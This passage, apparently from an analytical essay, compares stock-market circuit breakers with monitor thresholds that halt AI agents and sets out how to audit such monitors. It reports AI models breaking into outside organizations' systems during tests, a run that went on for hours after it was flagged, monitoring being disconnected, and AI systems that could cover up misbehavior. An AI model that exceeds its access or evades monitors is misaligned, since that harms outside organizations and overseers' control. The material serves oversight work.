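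The futures market made a related change in October 2020. S&P 500 futures now resume trading five minutes before shares do, so investors have some idea of the right price when the main market reopens. A company could also restart an agent in stages, for instance by letting it read files and explain its next steps before it regains permission to change anything.

### What four halts in March 2020 could show

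The 7% threshold went unused for almost eight years, and then trading halted four times in eight trading days as COVID-19 spread.

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point that day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 am | −8.01% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 am | −9.58% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 am | −12.18% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 pm | −9.83% |

Trading in all of the more than 9,000 stocks and funds stopped in time, and every S&P 500 stock was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Options markets were less reliable. About 5,000 options trades went through after the halts began, and the exchanges had to cancel them.

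It is harder to say whether the halts calmed the market. The Working Group concluded that they did, partly because prices were less volatile afterwards. In its 2022 order, the SEC made the thresholds permanent but regarded this evidence as inconclusive. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening bell, so there was hardly any earlier trading to compare with. Prices also normally steady as the morning goes on, even without a halt. The SEC was more confident that the halts had done no harm.

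Other research is mixed. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices swung more just after trading resumed, and that the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But trading volume rose, and investors bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest. Investment Executive reports that a study by the exchanges' trade group also found wider gaps, but less selling pressure and more stable returns.

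The difference between a halt working as designed and doing good matters just as much for agents. A company can easily check that its monitor stops a run within 35 seconds of a score crossing the threshold. That check is useful, but it doesn't show that the stopped runs would have done any harm.

### The magnet effect

Chinese regulators introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it after four trading days. A fall of 5% in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, halted trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7% closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule, the index took more than two hours of trading to fall 5%. After the halt, the fall reached 7% in about six minutes. On 7 January, it reached 7% about two minutes after the halt, and the market closed after roughly 14 minutes of trading.

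China's securities regulator partly blamed a magnet effect, in which prices fall faster as they near the level that triggers a halt. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam had argued in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994) that investors who fear being trapped by a halt sell earlier than they otherwise would.

For example, suppose a fund wants to sell half of its shares now and half in an hour, because selling everything at once would push the price down and cost it an extra $5,000. If a halt would trap the second half and cost the fund $50,000, the fund should sell everything now once the chance of a halt is above 10%. These early sales push the price closer to the threshold, which makes a halt more likely and gives the next fund a reason to sell.

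Subrahmanyam also considered an asset that trades in two markets. A circuit breaker in the main market can push traders into the smaller one, where prices then become more volatile.

Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing reach a similar result in a different way in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024). Their model has two groups of investors, optimists and pessimists, and the optimists borrow money to buy more shares. While the market is open, an optimist can sell as prices fall and repay the loan. Investors can't sell during a halt, so nobody can safely hold shares with borrowed money through one. The optimists therefore have to cut their holdings by the time the halt begins, and the price at that moment is what pessimists are willing to pay.

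Investors know this in advance, so prices are lower and swing more as the market nears the threshold. The circuit breaker makes the market more likely to reach the threshold. The extra volatility is greatest when pessimists own only a small share of the wealth, because prices then normally reflect the optimists' view and have further to drop.

Evidence for a magnet effect, in which prices speed up as they near a limit, varies by market. David Cho, Jeffrey Russell, George Tiao and Ruey Tsay (2003) studied Taiwan, where a stock could move by at most 7% a day. They found the effect near the upper limit, but only weak evidence of it near the lower one. David Abad and Roberto Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain, where reaching a limit led to a short auction.

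Investors in China had reasons to sell besides the circuit breaker. The currency was falling, and a six-month ban on sales by large shareholders was about to end. Later that month, Chinese shares fell by about 6% in a day with no circuit breaker in place, so the circuit breaker didn't cause every large fall. It may still have caused the rush to sell between 5% and 7%.

In 2016, advisers to the SEC cited China as a reason to raise the first US threshold back to 10%. The MWCB Working Group disagreed after March 2020, finding no evidence of a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It noted that the index kept falling after each halt at 7%, and that on 11 March it fell 6.07% without reaching the threshold.

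This is fairly weak evidence. The magnet effect is about how fast prices approach a threshold, so their movement after passing it tells us little about the effect. Under the current rules, the index had fallen at least 6% on five days, and on four of them it went on to reach 7%. That probably wasn't due to a magnet effect. A common rule of thumb for stock prices is that a fall twice as large is about eight times as rare. By that rule, 63% of days with a 6% fall would reach 7% without a magnet effect, and four or more out of five would do so about 39% of the time. On 4 April 2025, the index again fell by about 6% without reaching 7%. With so few cases, the data are consistent with either a weak magnet effect or none.

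The length of the halt probably explains much of the difference between markets. If a short halt would cost the fund in the example only $10,000, the fund would keep to its plan until the chance of a halt passed 50%. The most suspicious falls, in October 1997 and January 2016, both came as the market approached a threshold that closed it for the day. In 1997 the Dow fell about seven times as fast between the two halts as it had on average before the first. By contrast, Spain's auctions were short, and the US halts at 7% and 13% last 15 minutes.

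The gap between thresholds matters too. China's were only two percentage points apart, so the market reopened close to the threshold for a full closure. If US markets had closed for the day at 9%, the same price moves would have closed them on three of the four days in March 2020.

For agents, this favors short pauses over permanent halts, and a wide gap between the score that pauses a run and the score that ends it. People may rush when they expect a halt, so an engineer who thinks the monitor will soon end a four-day job might hurry its riskiest step. Agents may also respond to a threshold they know about, so a company shouldn't assume that scores just below it will always mean the same thing.

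### A market halt has no suspect

An AI company can't use market thresholds to decide what probability of harm should stop an agent, because those thresholds aren't probabilities. When the S&P 500 has fallen 7%, the fall is certain and the only doubt is whether a halt will help. A monitor's score, by contrast, is evidence about something hidden. An agent that is deleting files may have been told to, so a monitor that halts it may be wrong about whether it is misbehaving.

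A market-wide halt also stops every trader at once, so none can complain of being singled out, whereas a team whose agents keep getting halted may reasonably ask why. Trading resumes without anyone having to prove their innocence, and the 15 minutes are useful because they give buyers time to reconsider. Halting an agent for 15 minutes does no good unless someone investigates.

The trading firm Knight Capital is a closer comparison, because the fault lay in a single automated system and nothing halted it. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight spent the days before 1 August 2012 installing new software for sending orders to exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still contained a disused function, which the new orders set off.

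From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the order-sending system and an error. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. As a result, q was almost zero, as it would be with alarm fatigue, though nobody had ever treated the emails as alarms. If Knight had followed something like OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts, the system would have been off by 8:31, an hour before the market opened.

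Instead, the faulty server started trading at 9:30. Over about 45 minutes, Knight's system made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it hadn't meant to sell. It lost over $460 million, or around $10 million a minute. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which spread the fault to them.

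Rules based on prices would have caught only part of this. In 75 of the 154 stocks involved, Knight's trades made up over a fifth of the volume and helped move the price by more than 5%. In the others, the firm could build up large unwanted positions without moving prices nearly as much. A circuit breaker based on the state of the whole market can easily miss one participant's mistake.

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, covers this gap. It requires brokers that send orders directly to an exchange to have automatic controls that reject certain orders before they get there. These include orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size or because they repeat earlier ones. The broker must manage these controls directly and review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify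 them every year. Knight was the first firm the SEC penalized under the rule, and it paid $12 million.

Knight had a limit that could have helped, a $2 million cap on the account where the unwanted trades collected, but the firm hadn't connected it to anything that could stop orders. At the average rate that morning, the system passed the cap in under a second, and the final positions were more than 3,000 times the cap.

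A company could set similar caps on what an agent may spend, delete or send in one run. Such a cap needs no estimate of the probability of harm, and works even if the monitor finds nothing suspicious. It also limits L, which is usually the hardest figure in the cost rule to estimate. But the caps will become outdated, as the Dow thresholds did. If an agent's ordinary jobs grow from deleting 100 records to deleting 5,000, a cap of 1,000 will stop nearly all of them.

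## Auditing a halt threshold

A company's halt threshold needs auditing because no public figure shows when it has drifted, whereas anyone with a newspaper could work out that the Dow thresholds had shrunk. The auditor, who may work for the company or an outside evaluator, needs to find out how often the monitor halts harmless runs, how often it halts harmful ones too late or not at all, how quickly a halt takes effect, and who can change the threshold.

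Timing is the easiest of these to measure, but an auditor can measure the wrong interval. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to OpenAI's account of a run that its monitoring flagged within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the run three minutes later, but nobody stopped it for another two and a half hours. An auditor who measured only the time until review began would record 18 minutes and miss nearly 90% of the delay.

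### Selective labels

A halt threshold is hard to audit because of a problem statisticians call selective labels. A bank, for example, never learns whether the loan applicants it rejected would have repaid, so it can't easily tell whether it rejects too many. With a halt threshold, outcomes can be missing for both halted and unflagged runs. Once a run is halted, nobody can observe whether it would have done harm. Unflagged runs continue to the end, but people rarely examine them, and the harm an agent does can be much less obvious than a missed loan payment.

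This can make a mediocre monitor look excellent in a company's own statistics. At its best two-choice threshold of 52.7, the bell-curve monitor catches 77% of harmful runs. In 100 days it halts about 11,700 runs, of which 77 are harmful, and misses 23 other harmful runs. Suppose reviewers see only the record up to each halt and decide that one in ten halted runs would have become harmful. Suppose also that only eight of the 23 misses are ever discovered. The company would count about 1,170 correct halts and eight misses, and would report that its monitor catches 99% of harmful runs.

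### Letting halted runs continue in isolation

The most direct way to find out what a halted agent would have done is to resume it where it can't do any harm. The company copies the saved state and the files into a sealed environment, simulates the outside services, and lets the agent continue there.

One continuation isn't enough to show whether a halted run would have done harm. When OpenAI replayed past failures to test its new safeguards, it noted that an agent might not repeat the same action, because models behave partly at random and the rebuilt environment was imperfect. If a run would do harm three times in ten, a single continuation would miss the harm 70% of the time, and it takes nine to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Continuing every halted run nine times would add over 1,000 runs a day, a tenth of what the example fleet does. Auditing a random 20 halts a day would be more practical,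 and over 100 days they would include about 13 harmful runs.

An imitation also leaves out things like the colleague who would have refused the agent's request, and an agent may act differently in a place that looks like a test. The imitation must also be isolated from real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its models got into outside organizations' systems during tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. If a company continues its most suspicious runs, it is choosing the ones in which such a mistake would be worst.

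### Testing a new threshold beside the old one

Before changing its threshold, a company can record when the new one would have halted a run, while still halting runs at the old one. This works well for a stricter threshold. For example, lowering the threshold from 52.7 to 45 would halt about 550 more runs a day. During the test, those runs continue to the end, so reviewers can read a sample and see what the agents did.

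Past runs are a poor guide to how a looser threshold would perform. A threshold of 60 would spare about 100 harmless runs a day and let through 27 more harmful ones every 100 days, but the old threshold still stops all of these runs, so nobody sees what they would have done. It is also unclear how much later the looser threshold would have halted some of them, since a run that scored 55 at action 90 might have reached 62 by action 95. Unfortunately, a company under pressure to get work done usually wants the looser threshold.

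Auditors can also compare runs just above and just below the current threshold. A run that scores 52 is nearly the same as one that scores 53, except that the monitor halts the second, so any difference in the harm they do is probably due to the halt. The runs just below also show whether the threshold is set correctly. With the costs used earlier, the monitor should halt a run once its chance of harm passes 0.1%, so about 0.1% of the runs just below the threshold should turn out to be harmful. If the share is 1%, the threshold is far too high.

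This test is slow when harm is rare. About 34 runs a day score within one point below the threshold, which gives 3,400 runs in 100 days, and about three of those would be harmful. Three cases in 3,400 runs are consistent with a true harmful share from 0.02% to 0.26%. After 100 days, the test can therefore reveal a badly wrong threshold but is too imprecise to fine-tune one.

The company can learn more by letting a few randomly chosen runs just above the threshold continue. Halting and continuing are equally good on average at the threshold, so the experiment adds little expected loss. Releasing five runs a day that score between 52.7 and 54 would add about one unit of expected loss a day. That figure includes a small chance of a very large loss, so the monitor should block any deletions, payments or outgoing messages from the released runs.

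### Reading runs that the monitor let through

Some of the worst misses may score far below the threshold, so someone also has to read runs that the monitor let through. Picking them at random hardly works. A random sample of 10,000 runs from the example fleet contains one harmful run on average, and contains none 37% of the time. Since the monitor has already halted about three-quarters of the harmful runs, a reviewer would have to read about 43,000 runs on average to find one that it missed, which would take one person about four years at ten minutes per run.

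| Score | Runs not halted a day | Harmful runs missed in 100 days | Runs to read for each miss found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 to 52.7 | 551 | 16.5 | about 3,300 |
| 35 to 45 | 2,417 | 6.1 | about 40,000 |
| Below 35 | 6,915 | 0.6 | about 1.1 million |

Reviewers should read mostly high-scoring runs and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose they read 100 runs a day: 80 from the top score band, 15 from the middle and five from the bottom. In 100 days they would find about 2.4 missed harmful runs, ten times as many as if they chose runs at random. They read about one in seven of the runs in the top band, so each miss they find there counts as about seven when they estimate the total.

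A find in the bottom band is harder to interpret. It would represent nearly 1,400 misses, but a single find is far too little evidence for an estimate that large. The find might be a fluke, or the monitor might fail to detect some kind of harm, so the company would need to investigate the case itself.

Choosing runs by score also relies on the monitor being audited, so it helps to choose some runs by other evidence. Anthropic did this on a large scale after its incidents. It had found the first three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and found a fourth incident from January.

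Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude, its AI model, read the 9.2 million (about 2%) that this first stage picked out. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

The search found all four incidents again, which is encouraging, but a search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The four came from tests built by the same partner, so they are probably more like one another than like an incident nobody has found yet.

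### Planting harmful runs

An auditor can also plant harmful runs instead of waiting for real ones. In an environment with fake passwords and copied records, the company has an agent do something that would otherwise be harmful and sees whether the monitor halts it. The auditor knows which action would do the harm, so a planted run also shows whether the halt came late.

If the monitor halts all 59 planted runs in time, the auditor can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of runs like these. This is the same calculation that requires 59 harmless cases for a 5% limit on false alarms. If the monitor misses one run, the auditor needs 93 runs in total to reach the same conclusion, and if it misses two, 124.

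A 5% miss rate may be the wrong target, though. The bell-curve monitor misses 23% of harmful runs at its best threshold, so it would almost certainly fail this test. Lowering the threshold to about 43.6 would cut misses to 5%, but it would also cause about 880 needless halts a day and raise the cost from 350 units to 930. The auditor should first use the costs to work out what share of harmful runs the monitor should catch, then test whether it catches that share. Estimating a catch rate of 77% to within ten percentage points takes about 70 planted runs, and estimating it to within five takes about 270.

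The bigger problem is that planted runs may not resemble real ones. Testers can plant only the kinds of harm they think of, often based on known incidents, and they tend to make the harm obvious enough that everyone will agree on it. If planted runs score 65 on average and real ones 60, the monitor catches 89% of the planted runs but 77% of the real ones, so the miss rate measured in the audit is about half the true rate. Real harm may also build up over several days, while testers usually want results sooner. If 59 planted runs are variations on only three ideas, they provide about as much evidence as a few independent cases, far less than 59 would.

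Recorded incidents are real, but the developers have often already used them to improve the monitor. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current internal traffic. This combination seems sensible. It would also help if people who hadn't built the monitor wrote the simulated attacks.

Test results also go out of date, as the Dow thresholds did. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. A company should therefore repeat its planted tests with every new model, even if the monitor hasn't changed.

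### Halt logs and drills

Most of these checks depend on records that the company has to start keeping before anyone asks for them. A useful halt log would contain at least the following:

| Entry | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|
| Versions of the monitor and the threshold | Whether a change in the number of halts came from the agents or the settings |
| The score and the evidence behind it | Whether the monitor had a good reason to halt the run |
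| Times of the suspicious action, alarm, decision, stop order and last action | Where the delay arose and whether the halt was late |
| Work lost and hours spent waiting | Whether the company's figure for c is right |
| Later verdict, with the reviewer's name | How many halts were needless |
| Overrides, with reasons | Who resumed the run and whether they had read the evidence |

The log should also keep the highest score of every run, including runs the monitor never halted. Auditors need these scores to work out how often a different threshold would have halted a run.

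A reviewer who knows that the monitor halted a run will probably look harder for something wrong with it. Reviewers would be fairer if they read halted and unhalted runs mixed together, with the monitor's scores hidden and the records cut off at similar points. Having two people judge some of the runs separately would show how much the verdicts depend on the reviewer.

The records also have to be trustworthy. Rein argues that companies should treat the systems that record and display agents' work as critical to security, because an agent's own output can't be trusted. OpenAI's September training guidelines call for tamper-proof records of what agents do in training, evaluations and internal use, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

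A company learns little from ordinary halts about how halting a large job at 3 a.m. on a Sunday would go, so it has to stop one on purpose. In a halt drill, someone triggers a halt on a harmless run without warning the staff and measures the time from the trigger to the agent's last action. They should also check that the agent's scripts have stopped, that its credentials no longer work, and that the run can resume.

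A company that promises to stop a model's output within 35 seconds would need 59 successful drills in a row to be 95% confident that at least 95% of stops meet the limit. At one drill a week, that takes more than a year, so it makes sense to automate the simple drills and use the unannounced ones to test people. OpenAI built Control Room to keep working when other systems fail, and the surest way to test that is to switch some of those systems off.

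### Keeping the threshold from creeping up

Staff see needless halts far more often than misses, so most of the pressure is to raise the threshold. Suppose a team with a deadline asks the company to raise the bell-curve monitor's threshold by one point, from 52.7 to 53.7. The change would prevent 27 needless halts a day, and the monitor would miss only about three more harmful runs every 100 days. Each such change may have seemed reasonable, but after seven of them the threshold is 59.7 and the monitor misses 49% of harmful runs, up from 23%.

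The company can guard against this by making the threshold harder to raise than to lower. Anyone on call could lower it immediately. Raising it would require agreement from someone outside the team that wants the change, a written estimate of the downsides, and a test on stored runs. Any exception for a deadline should expire automatically. The company would also have to review emergency reductions after a few weeks, because otherwise the threshold would only go down and operators would have more reason to switch the monitor off.

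OpenAI's guidelines include similar checks on whole training runs. OpenAI wants the safety documentation for each run to grow into a full safety case (a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk), though it calls this an "aspirational north star". As 华尔街见闻 describes the process, someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the argument, and each of them can veto the run. The run's leader is directly responsible for the safety argument and the response to any incident, and safety counts in performance reviews. A dissenting report would be a good place to challenge a halt threshold.

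The guidelines also call for monitoring with high recall, meaning it catches most known kinds of misbehavior. Any monitor can achieve high recall by halting enough runs, so an auditor can test this requirement only if it sets a figure for recall and a limit on needless halts.

### Whether a monitor can interrupt less without catching less

OpenAI ran its replay test before restoring access to the model and kept tuning its conservative session-pausing monitor afterwards. The test therefore can't show whether OpenAI made the monitor interrupt people less without weakening it. OpenAI reported seeing no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since restoring access. But even if such circumventions happened once every 100 days on average, a month would pass without one 74% of the time, and OpenAI might not notice every case.

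Running the old and new versions on the same cases would give better evidence. On stored harmless runs, the new version should pause fewer. On harmful runs that the old version caught, it should pause every one, and no later than before. If it does so in a test of 59 such runs, the company can be 95% confident that the new version misses fewer than 5% of the harmful runs the old one caught.

Even a 5% loss would amount to about 38 units a day in the example fleet, so the tuning would have to prevent at least 38 needless halts a day to be worthwhile. Ruling out a 1% loss takes 299 runs.

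OpenAI could publish these results without revealing how its monitor works. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' claims about safety are too imprecise to verify or disprove. The claim "without weakening the safeguards" is an example, at least until OpenAI says how large a loss would count as weakening them.

### What outsiders have been able to check

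Outside reviewers often have to rely on what a company writes about its own monitoring. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but redacted nothing.

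Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. This is a good reason to let an auditor see individual cases as well as summaries. An auditor of a halt threshold would also need to plant cases of their own.

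Anthropic's report separates asynchronous monitoring, which reviews an agent's work without making it wait, from measures that block actions. An audit of halts needs to make the same distinction, because a monitor that reads transcripts the next day can't halt the agent in time.

Members of Congress have asked for the underlying records. In his September letter, Casar complains that OpenAI gave hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access to evidence about the July incident instead of releasing the logs. The investigators could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excludes the clearest late halt of the incident, on 19 July.

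Casar also asks about reported cases in which monitoring systems were disconnected during earlier tests, and asks how often a model used inside the company acted outside its authorized limits in the past year. An answer to the second question would help outsiders estimate a base rate. Full logs may contain passwords and private data, which is a fair reason to withhold some of them from the public, but not to let the company choose which days an investigator may examine.

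### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to give the people overseeing a system a stop button or similar way to halt it safely. This requirement doesn't apply yet. As Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains, a recent amendment delayed sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include the rules on human oversight.

According to the National Law Review, the amendment came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the date for stand-alone systems, in areas such as employment, credit and critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for AI built into regulated products is 2 August 2028 (Data Protection Report, 2026). Many coding agents would probably fall outside the high-risk categories.

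Representative Lieu introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. The bill would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to stop a model's output, cut off its users and shut it down, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to act and would then verify that it had obeyed.

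Neither the Act nor the bill specifies how likely harm must be before a monitor halts an agent, or how often the monitor may be wrong. The bill comes closer by directing the Secretary to consider measures that match the severity and immediacy of the risk, and whether those measures could disrupt critical infrastructure. These are roughly L and c for a whole model. But a company could comply with both and still set its threshold so high that its monitor never halts anything.

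The bill's definition of an incident also excludes anything that happens during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a system's weaknesses) or other structured testing. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when they broke into Hugging Face's systems, so the July incident might not have counted.
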